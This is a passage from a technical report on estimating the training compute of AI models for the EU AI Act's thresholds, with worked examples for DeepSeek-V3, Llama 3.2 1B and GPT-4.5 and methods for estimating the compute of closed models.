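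Distillation can also lower the modification compute. A modifier can considerably change the original model's capabilities by training it to imitate a stronger model, and still stay well below the one-third threshold because the stronger model's training doesn't count. The compute criterion wouldn't cover such a modification, but the Commission could still rely on the underlying test of whether the model has changed significantly.

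Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of cumulative compute creates incentives for designs that "comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting". The exclusion of public synthetic data may be another loophole. A company modifying a systemic-risk model could publish the data it had generated and, on the Commission's wording, stop counting the compute used to generate it, though this would also give the data to its competitors. Original developers also have a reason to keep their counted compute under 10^25 FLOP. A developer that relies on distillation to do so also lowers the threshold for everyone who later modifies its model.

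## Estimating from model size or from hardware

In Annex A.2 of the Guidelines, the European Commission describes two methods for estimating training compute. The architecture-based approach multiplies the model's size by the amount of data it processed in training. The hardware-based approach multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they ran. Providers may use another method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%. A modifier's choice depends mostly on what the original developer has published, since the architecture-based approach needs a token count and the hardware-based approach needs chip-hours.

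### Parameters and tokens

The Commission's general formula for the architecture-based approach is the number of training passes multiplied by the operations in each pass. For large dense language models, in which every parameter works on every token, this reduces to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processed. This approximation comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which the Commission cites as the source.

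The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token in ordinary training, with 2 in the forward pass and 4 in passing the error back and calculating the change to the weight. Matrix multiplication with these weights accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in training, so 6PD is close to the total.

Some publications count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, counts the pair as two FLOP because chip manufacturers typically do the same. An analyst who finds a compute figure that counts each pair as one operation has to double it.

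In Annex A.3, the European Commission estimates the compute of eight unnamed models, six of them with this formula. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Model C has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model used more compute, so a modifier can't judge the original model's compute from its parameter count alone.

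### Where the formula fails

The formula leaves out part of attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the tokens before it. The cost of these comparisons depends on the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues give the operations per token in a forward pass as:

2P + 2 × (number of layers) × (context length) × (width)

The width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. In a standard design, P is about 12 × (number of layers) × (width)^2. Dividing the second term by the first gives the fraction that attention adds, which is about (context length) / (12 × width). The simple formula therefore works if the width is much larger than a twelfth of the context length.

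Footnote 13 of the Commission's Guidelines misstates this condition by comparing a twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width. For a context of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is about 10,900, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that, so the test as written would never show that 6PD is too low. Using the width instead shows that a model of width 4,096 needs about 17% more compute than 6PD if it trains on texts of 8,192 tokens, and 3.7 times as much as 6PD if the texts are 131,072 tokens long.

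Developers usually do most of their training on shorter texts, which keeps the error small. Erben and colleagues checked the formula against Llama 3.1 405B, for which only about 5% of training used texts of 131,000 tokens and most of the rest used about 8,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and their detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The error depends on the length of the training texts, which can be much shorter than the model's advertised maximum context.

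With mixture-of-experts models, using the wrong parameter count causes a much larger error. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "some dense" models. Its general formula counts the operations the model performs, and parameters that are inactive for a token add none. Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI therefore both use active parameters.

D has to count each token every time the model trains on it. The European Commission illustrates this with Model G, which has 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times. That comes to about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An analyst who used the dataset's size as D would get less than 10^21 FLOP.

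For small models, the estimate also depends on how the analyst treats embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of values. Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* leaves embeddings out of P because looking up a token takes almost no arithmetic. But a model also needs a table of the same size to turn its final values into scores for the next token, and that step, which the paper also omits, does take arithmetic. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that ignoring embedding parameters and their operations can bias estimates for small models. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the tables are too small a share to matter.

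### Chips, time and utilisation

The Commission's hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

Here, N is the number of chips, not the number of parameters, and L is how long they ran, in seconds. Developers often publish the product of the two as GPU-hours, which the analyst multiplies by 3,600 to get GPU-seconds. If the number of chips changed during training, the analyst calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

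A chip count without a duration gives only a rough range. Mistral Large 3, for example, reportedly trained on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At 989 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) per chip and 40% utilisation, each 30 days of training adds about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues say leading training runs usually last two to four months. The total would then be between 6 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the systemic-risk threshold.

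H is the chip's peak theoretical speed, which the manufacturer publishes, but each chip has several peaks, one for each numerical precision. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, manufacturers typically advertise the speed at the lowest precision the chip supports. Anyone who uses that number for a model trained at higher precision will overestimate its compute. The problem can be worse for older models. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, whose developers did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units, and estimates that these unknowns could change the result by a factor of four.

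U, or utilisation, is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved, and it is the weakest input. An analyst can count chips and look up their peak speed, but only the developer can measure utilisation, and few developers publish it. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60% for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% for large training runs. The European Commission assumes 50% in both of its hardware examples without explaining why. At 50%, the estimate for one of them, an image generator called Model B, is about 10^23 FLOP, but at any utilisation below 46% it would fall below the threshold for general-purpose models.

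Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time moving data or waiting for other chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes this for a large Chinese model trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Each training step took 19.9 seconds, and chips spent about 2.1 of those seconds waiting for work from other chips. Up to 20 of the processing units on each chip handled communication instead of training arithmetic.

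Published utilisation figures are not all comparable. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations that training requires. Hardware FLOP utilisation also counts the recomputation of activations, so it can be about a third higher. Monitoring software often reports a third quantity, the share of time a chip was doing any work. This share cannot be used as U, because it can be close to 100% while the chip runs at less than half its peak speed.

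### DeepSeek-V3 both ways

DeepSeek has published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to test both methods. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it sends each token through one shared expert and eight of 256 others, so only 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 2.66 million H800 GPU hours. The H800's peak 16-bit speed is 989 TFLOP/s.

| Method | Main assumption | Estimate (FLOP) | One third (FLOP) |
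|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Architecture, with attention | 250 billion FLOP per token | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | Measured utilisation of 38.9% | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | Assumed utilisation of 50% | 4.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 8-bit peak speed, assumed utilisation of 50% | 9.5 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
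| Architecture | All 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |

The best estimate is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because two methods give it. Zhao and colleagues report about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, while 6P gives 222 billion. Their two utilisation figures show that attention explains the gap. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so it needs only half of the full table of comparisons. Counting that half gives 385 TFLOP/s per chip (38.9% of peak), and counting the whole table gives 432 TFLOP/s (43.7%). The unneeded half therefore accounts for 47 TFLOP/s, and the needed half must account for the same amount. Subtracting 47 from 385 leaves 338 TFLOP/s for everything else, or about 220 billion FLOP per token, which is nearly identical to the 6P figure.

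The Commission's assumption of 50% utilisation gives 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 28% too high. The simple architecture formula gives an estimate about 11% too low. A modifier far from the threshold could tolerate either error. Using DeepSeek's total of 2.79 million hours, which includes later training stages, would raise the hardware estimates by about 5%.

Mismatched precision causes a larger error. DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is about twice as high as for 16-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the precision used in training, which is correct if the utilisation figure refers to the same peak. But Zhao and colleagues measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak. Against the 8-bit peak, utilisation would be about 19%. An analyst who combined the 8-bit peak with the usual 50% would get 9.5 × 10^24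 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold.

Using all 671 billion parameters multiplies the architecture estimate by 18. This puts the model well above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. It also raises the one-third threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier could use five times as much compute as DeepSeek did and still believe it was below a third.

A modifier with both kinds of data can catch such mistakes by calculating the utilisation at which the two methods agree. For DeepSeek-V3, 6PD divided by N × L × H gives a plausible 35% with active parameters but about 630% with total parameters, which is impossible because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

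### Model H and Llama 3.2 1B

The same check raises doubts about one of the European Commission's examples. Model H in Annex A.3 is a language model with 1 billion parameters. The Commission takes its training time of 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB of memory from its model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. Multiplying that time by 989 TFLOP/s and 50% utilisation gives the published estimate of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the highest of the eight.

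Model H is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B, because Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists the same number of hours on the same type of chip. The card also lists 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens, which give only 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP under the architecture formula. The hardware-based estimate is ten times higher, so the two fall on opposite sides of 10^23, the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. They would agree only if the chips had run at about 5% of peak speed, far below the usual range.

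The larger model on the same model card suggests why. Llama 3.2 3B has 3.21 billion parameters, 2.6 times as many, but took 460,000 hours, only 1.24 times as long. The extra 90,000 hours went to training nearly 2 billion more parameters on up to 9 trillion tokens, which implies a normal utilisation of about 33%. At that rate, training the smaller model would have taken about 56,000 hours. The remaining 314,000 or so seem to have gone to work that hardly depends on the model's size. Two data points can't prove this, but they fit this explanation better than the idea that the chips were uniformly slow.

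The unusual training method may explain why training took that many hours. Meta made the model by removing parameters from a larger one (pruning), then used distillation to recover the lost performance. In distillation, the model was trained to match the scores that Llama 3.1 8B and 70B gave to possible next tokens. Handling those scores may have slowed training. Some of the hours might also have been spent running the larger models, although Meta separately lists 86,000 hours for generating scores. Meta does not break down the 370,000 hours further.

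The cause matters because running a teacher model probably counts towards training compute, whereas waiting adds no FLOP. At 30–50% utilisation, the 86,000 hours come to between 0.9 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta does not say how the hours divide between the two models. Adding even half of that compute to Model H's own 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP gives between 1.1 and 1.4 × 10^23, and adding all of it gives between 1.6 and 2.2 × 10^23. Either way, Model H is still above 10^23, but at a sixth to a third of the Commission's figure. Counting the training of the larger model that Meta pruned would raise the total again, probably by a lot.

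The Commission used the eight models to justify its 10^23 line, and the other seven support that line well enough without Model H. But the error would be serious for a company modifying Llama 3.2 1B. A third of 6.5 × 10^23 is about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train all the model's parameters on 29 trillion tokens. The company could process more than three times as much data as Meta did and still appear to be below the one-third threshold.

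### Choosing between the methods

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough information to use both. The two estimates for each model differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when analysts had to guess some inputs. The basic estimates for DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, differ by almost exactly the average factor. The tenfold gap for Llama 3.2 1B is far larger than normal.

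For regulation, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based approach. It is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require developers to reveal their architecture or dataset size. A regulator could also roughly check the estimate against the chip supplier's records. Its main weakness is that it gives a single total, so an analyst can't separate computation that counts from computation that doesn't when both ran on the same chips.

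Most of these advantages are of little use to a modifier, which can't demand utilisation records from the original developer. If the weights are open, the modifier needs only a published token count to complete the architecture-based estimate. Epoch AI also prefers this method when it has enough information, because hardware estimates typically depend on an assumed utilisation. The hardware-based approach is better if the developer has published chip-hours but no token count, or has used a training technique that 6PD doesn't describe.

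In their proposed guidance for providers, Erben and colleagues recommend using both methods and taking the harmonic mean. For estimates a and b, this is 2ab / (a + b), which is closer to the smaller one. For DeepSeek-V3, it gives 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, near the best estimate. A lower estimate is also safer for a modifier because it gives a lower threshold. For Llama 3.2 1B, the harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but this figure doesn't show that the two estimates differ tenfold. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed calculation when the methods deviate significantly, and a modifier should do one before relying on either estimate.

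### The token ratio

The one-third rule depends only on the ratio of the modifier's compute to the original model's, so a modifier often needs neither estimate. In full fine-tuning, the parameter count cancels, and the ratio is about the number of new tokens divided by D, the number of original training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a modifier would reach the threshold at about 4.9 trillion. The modifier doesn't need to know how many parameters are active. If both companies train on texts of similar length, the attention compute that 6PD leaves out also cancels.

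Other kinds of training use a different number of operations per parameter, so the multipliers no longer cancel. The table shows how many tokens each kind needs to reach a third of the original compute, assuming the original developer trained all the parameters in the ordinary way.

| Modification | FLOP per parameter per token | Tokens needed | For DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6 | D/3 | 4.9 trillion |
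| Low-rank fine-tuning | About 4 | D/2 | 7.4 trillion |
| Direct preference optimisation | 8 | D/4 | 3.7 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning, ten answers generated for each one used | 26 | D/13 | 1.1 trillion |

For Tülu 405B, AllenAI used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues count 8 FLOP because running each token through a frozen copy of the model adds a forward pass. The last row counts only the tokens the modifier trains on and includes generation, which the Guidelines may or may not require for an ordinary model.

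The shortcut also fails when a modifier trains on longer texts. At a length of 4,096 tokens, attention takes about 30 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 250 billion FLOP per token. At 131,072 tokens, 32 times as long, attention takes about 32 times as much compute, or nearly 1 trillion FLOP per token. The total per token is then almost five times the original, so the modifier reaches the threshold after about 1 trillion tokens instead of 4.9 trillion. A company that adapts a model to read long documents could therefore cross the threshold with far less data than the token ratio implies.

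The parameter count cancels only if the model stays the same size. A modifier that removes half the parameters before training uses half as much compute per token, so it needs two thirds of D to reach the threshold. A modifier that doubles the active parameters needs a sixth of D.

The ratio also leaves out any computation the original developer used beyond ordinary training, such as for reinforcement learning. This makes the original figure too low, so the threshold is lower and therefore cautious. Leaving out the modifier's own extra computation has the opposite effect, because it makes the modification look smaller than it is.

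If the developer has published chip-hours but not tokens, the modifier can compare chip-hours instead. When both companies use the same type of chip at the same precision and utilisation, H and U cancel, so the ratio of chip-hours equals the ratio of compute. A third of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training time is about 890,000 H800 hours. Utilisation will rarely be identical, but the modifier can measure its own. If its chips ran at 20% of peak and the original developer's at 40%, they would perform half as much computation per hour, so the modifier would need twice as many chip-hours to reach the threshold.

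## Estimating when size, data and hardware are all undisclosed

For many closed models, the developer publishes neither a token count nor chip-hours, so outsiders can't use either of the Guidelines' two formulas. Analysts instead estimate compute from what they can observe, such as the model's test scores, its price and speed, the facts it has memorised, and what its developer has built, spent and said. None of these methods comes close to the 30% accuracy that the Guidelines expect of alternative approaches. But analysts can still use them to tell whether the original model took around 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP to train, which is enough for a modifier whose own compute is far from the threshold.

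### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Many published estimates for closed models come from Epoch AI, which grades the entries in its model database. Each grade stands for a 90% confidence interval, given as the factor by which the true value may be higher or lower.

| Grade | Error factor | Interval around 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 | The developer reports the figure, or everything needed except utilisation |
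| Likely | 10 | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 | Further details, such as numerical precision, are missing |
| Speculative | 31 | About 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 | Most inputs are plausible ranges |

Even an estimate graded Confident may be off by a factor of three in either direction. The grade reflects the least certain of three values (training compute, parameters and dataset size), so a well-documented compute figure can get a low grade if the parameter count is a guess.

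Epoch AI also keeps a list of models above 10^25 FLOP and labels each estimate there high-precision, low-precision or speculative. These labels don't exactly match the scale used in its database. GPT-4's estimate is low-precision on the list, but the database documentation gives it as the example of a Speculative estimate. It therefore helps to check which scale a label comes from before using the figure.

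### Benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of language models. Epoch AI uses this relationship to estimate the compute of closed models in four steps:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using the models with known compute.
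3. Find the point on each curve that matches the closed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results across all benchmarks.

The curve is S-shaped because weak models score near chance, strong ones score near 100%, and most of the improvement happens in between. The method therefore works best in the middle of the curve. On a standard logistic curve, a one-percentage-point error in the score shifts the logarithm of the compute estimate about five times as much at a score of 95% as at 50%. This problem is growing because leading models now score close to the maximum on many of the best-known benchmarks.

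To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The table shows some of the results. The last two rows come from a test that left out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
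| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimates for Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B are above 10^25 FLOP, but the true figures are below it, so the method would have put both models in the wrong legal class.

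The error is probably larger for current closed models, because they differ from the models behind the curves in three ways, all of which make the estimate too high. One is that newer models use better algorithms, so they reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI allowed for this by fitting its curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to give a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it did estimate this way.

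*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared 30 open-weight models and found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month at a fixed number of parameters. Some of that gain may reflect extra compute, because developers have also been training models of a given size on more tokens. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, barely changed, though Li had data for only ten models.

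Distillation has a similar effect, because a student model's scores partly reflect the training of its teacher, which the Guidelines exclude.

Reasoning training distorts the estimate most. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, although that figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. Reasoning models also use extra computation when they answer, which raises their scores without adding to training compute. Epoch AI therefore doesn't apply the benchmark method to them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of how compute and other factors affect scores, also excludes reasoning models.

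An analyst can instead estimate the base model's training compute and add an allowance for the reasoning training. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that this training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model, presumably GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a reasoning model built on it would total roughly 10^25 to 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The 30% ceiling was reasonable for 2024 but is probably too low for later reasoning models.

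Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compares them by user preference. Meta trained Movie Gen with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Viewers preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, and both companies had far more hardware than most rivals, so Epoch AI concluded that these models probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. A modifier can't calculate the one-third threshold from this comparison because it doesn't produce a specific compute estimate for either model.

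### Price and generation speed

A model's price per token reflects the computation needed to process that token, which is about 2 FLOP per active parameter. An analyst can therefore estimate the number of active parameters by converting the price per token into FLOP and dividing by two.

For example, suppose a developer charges $1 per million input tokens and rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, about the going rate in Epoch AI's cost estimates. At 40% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed, a dollar buys about 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP. Spread over a million tokens, that is 7.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token, enough for about 360 billion active parameters. If half the price is profit, the estimate falls to 180 billion. The developer may also use cheaper chips, use lower precision or sell below cost, any of which would raise the estimate.

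Generation speed also puts an upper limit on the number of active parameters. To generate a token, the chips have to read the active weights from memory. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes per second, so at 100 tokens per second they can read at most 270 billion bytes per token. With one byte per weight, the model has no more than about 270 billion active parameters. The limit fails if the service uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, reading its weights only once. It also fails if the developer spreads the model over more chips than the analyst assumed.

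Li puts the uncertainty of such estimates at more than a factor of two, mainly because outsiders don't know the hardware or how the provider groups requests. But even an exact parameter count would not reveal the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 on 400 per active parameter, and Model C, the smallest language model in the Commission's annex, on 60,000. A model with 100 billion active parameters would have taken 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at Llama's ratio and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at DeepSeek-V3's.

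The public training-data summary can raise the low end of this range. If it puts the text data above 10 trillion tokens, and the developer used all of it at least once, the same model took at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Price and speed data are probably most useful when combined with the summary in this way. But the modifier needs a minimum for active parameters to get a minimum for compute, and speed data give only a maximum.

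### What a model has memorised

Two studies from 2026 estimate a closed model's size from its answers alone. Both assume that a model with more parameters can memorise more.

Li asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year a little-known museum opened or the field of a rarely cited computer scientist. He discarded 89 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Among 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, so a closed model's score can be used to estimate its size. When Li estimated each open model's size using only the other open models, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size, and the 90% prediction interval extended a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

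The largest errors came from post-training. Li's method estimated about 490 billion parameters for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron that has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Some models also decline to answer when unsure, which looks the same as not knowing the answer. For Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 without extended reasoning, the estimates are 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters, respectively. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

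The scoring rules also affect the estimate. Li first estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Outside reviewers found that the scoring didn't match its description and that the results depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. After Li dropped the penalty and removed the faulty questions, the estimate fell to 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li warns that the true uncertainty is even wider for the largest models, because only two open-weight models in the calibration have more than about 1 trillion parameters.

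Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, takes a more cautious approach and estimates a lower bound on a model's size. He gave models fragments of 4 to 24 words from 37 famous texts, including the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*, and asked for the next word. Almost every model trains on these texts, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect size. He combined the results into a single index and fitted it to 19 dense open models, estimating their sizes to within a factor of two. For a closed model, he halves the estimate to get one lower bound. He uses the size of the largest dense model that the closed model clearly outperforms as a second, and reports the higher of the two.

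Nikolić's bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models he tested, but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. An analyst therefore cannot recover the true size by multiplying a bound by a constant. The table compares the two methods on three closed models.

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |
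| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |

The first column contains only minimums, so the results don't contradict each other. A modifier could run Nikolić's test through an API with about 123,000 short prompts if it can switch off the model's reasoning. Nikolić left out Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series because he couldn't switch off their reasoning.

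Both methods estimate a model's total parameters, but the formula for training compute needs its active parameters. Knowledge is stored across all of a model's experts, and Li found that scores follow total parameters more closely than active ones. For GPT-5.4, the estimated interval is 334 billion to 3.4 trillion total parameters. If between 5% and 25% of them are active and the model trained on 10 to 40 trillion tokens, its training compute is between 10^24 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range too wide for most purposes.

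Li's work also produced a test for shared weights that may be more useful. Models that share weights often hallucinate the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while models trained separately almost never do. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer in 89% of the cases where both were wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update. The share was below 10% for each pair of successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which suggests new training runs. A modifier with a compute estimate for one version of a model can use this test to judge whether the estimate also applies to the next. The evidence is thin, since the Claude Opus comparison rests on only nine questions.

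### Chips, construction dates and spending

A training run can't use more computation than the developer's chips could perform in the time available. Satellite images and construction records can show how large a data centre is and when it opened, and training must have ended before the model was released. At peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day. A model trained on them for 100 days therefore used less than 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and probably less than half of that.

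This gives an upper bound, because the developer may have used only part of the cluster or run several projects on it. Most modifiers want to show that their modification used less than a third of the original compute, but an upper bound can only show that it used more.

Company-wide spending gives a much looser bound. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI used. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would buy 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, several times the largest known training run from that period. Later budgets make the bound looser still. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, which covers more than training.

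The main objection to using such totals is that developers spend most of their research compute on something other than the final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
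| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the video models, the company's share falls to 12.2%.

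A tenth of a company's spending is an unreliable estimate of its main model's cost, because the shares cover all the models a company released in the period and differ by more than a factor of two across just three companies. The shares also measure spending, not compute. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. The OpenAI share also includes an estimate of GPT-4.5's training cost, so using it to estimate GPT-4.5 would be circular.

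Denain and Wu include synthetic data generation in the 80–90% of spending outside the final run, but the Guidelines count some of that computation toward the training compute of systemic-risk models. The relevant figure for the one-third rule therefore lies somewhere between the compute for the final run and total R&D compute, and outsiders can't tell where.

A known training cost for a particular model is much better evidence. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the reported training cost by a cloud company's rental price to get chip-hours, and estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The conversion depends on the rental price and on utilisation, which Denain and Wu assume is 15–35% for pre-training on the Nvidia H800. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. A dollar of reinforcement learning therefore buys much less computation than a dollar of pre-training,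 and few developers say how they divided the money between the two.

### Developers' remarks

Developers sometimes mention a cost or a comparison in passing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and the company made a similar comment about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Because such remarks are vague, Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet spans about a ninefold range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

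An estimate based on an earlier model carries over any error in that model's figure. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP and that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up version of it. It reasoned that Claude Opus 4, which is larger than Sonnet 4, took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It lists 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4 and labels the estimate speculative.

A comparison may also cover only one stage of training. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. Suppose both models used the same amount of compute for pre-training. If reinforcement learning took 1% as much compute as pre-training for Grok 3, the tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. If it took 10%, the total rises by about 82%. The increase in total compute therefore can't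 be estimated closely without knowing this ratio for Grok 3.

If the developer has said nothing, past trends are a poor guide to a model's training compute. Before GPT-5, each main generation of GPT used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue that trend. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

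### GPT-4.5 in full

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its size, data or hardware. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the rental price of the chips, because it had better evidence on the cluster and duration than on the model's compute. Multiplying the number of chips and the length of the run by the chips' peak speed and utilisation also gives an estimate in FLOP.

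Epoch AI's low and high values are its 10th and 90th percentiles. The utilisation range is the one Epoch AI uses for large training runs generally. The middle column is the geometric mean of the low and high values, the usual midpoint when uncertainty is multiplicative.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 | Satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate |
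| Days of training | 90 | 122 | 165 | Training probably ran from May to September |
| Peak speed per chip | 989 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | Nvidia's 16-bit figure |
| Utilisation | 30% | 39% | 50% | Typical range for large runs |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.2 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 7.0 × 10^26 | Product of the four inputs, with days converted to seconds |

The outer figures are more extreme than 10th and 90th percentiles, because the three uncertain inputs are unlikely to all be low or all be high. If the errors are independent and each input follows a log-normal distribution, the 80% range is about 1.4 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A third of the middle estimate is 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with an 80% range of about 4.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

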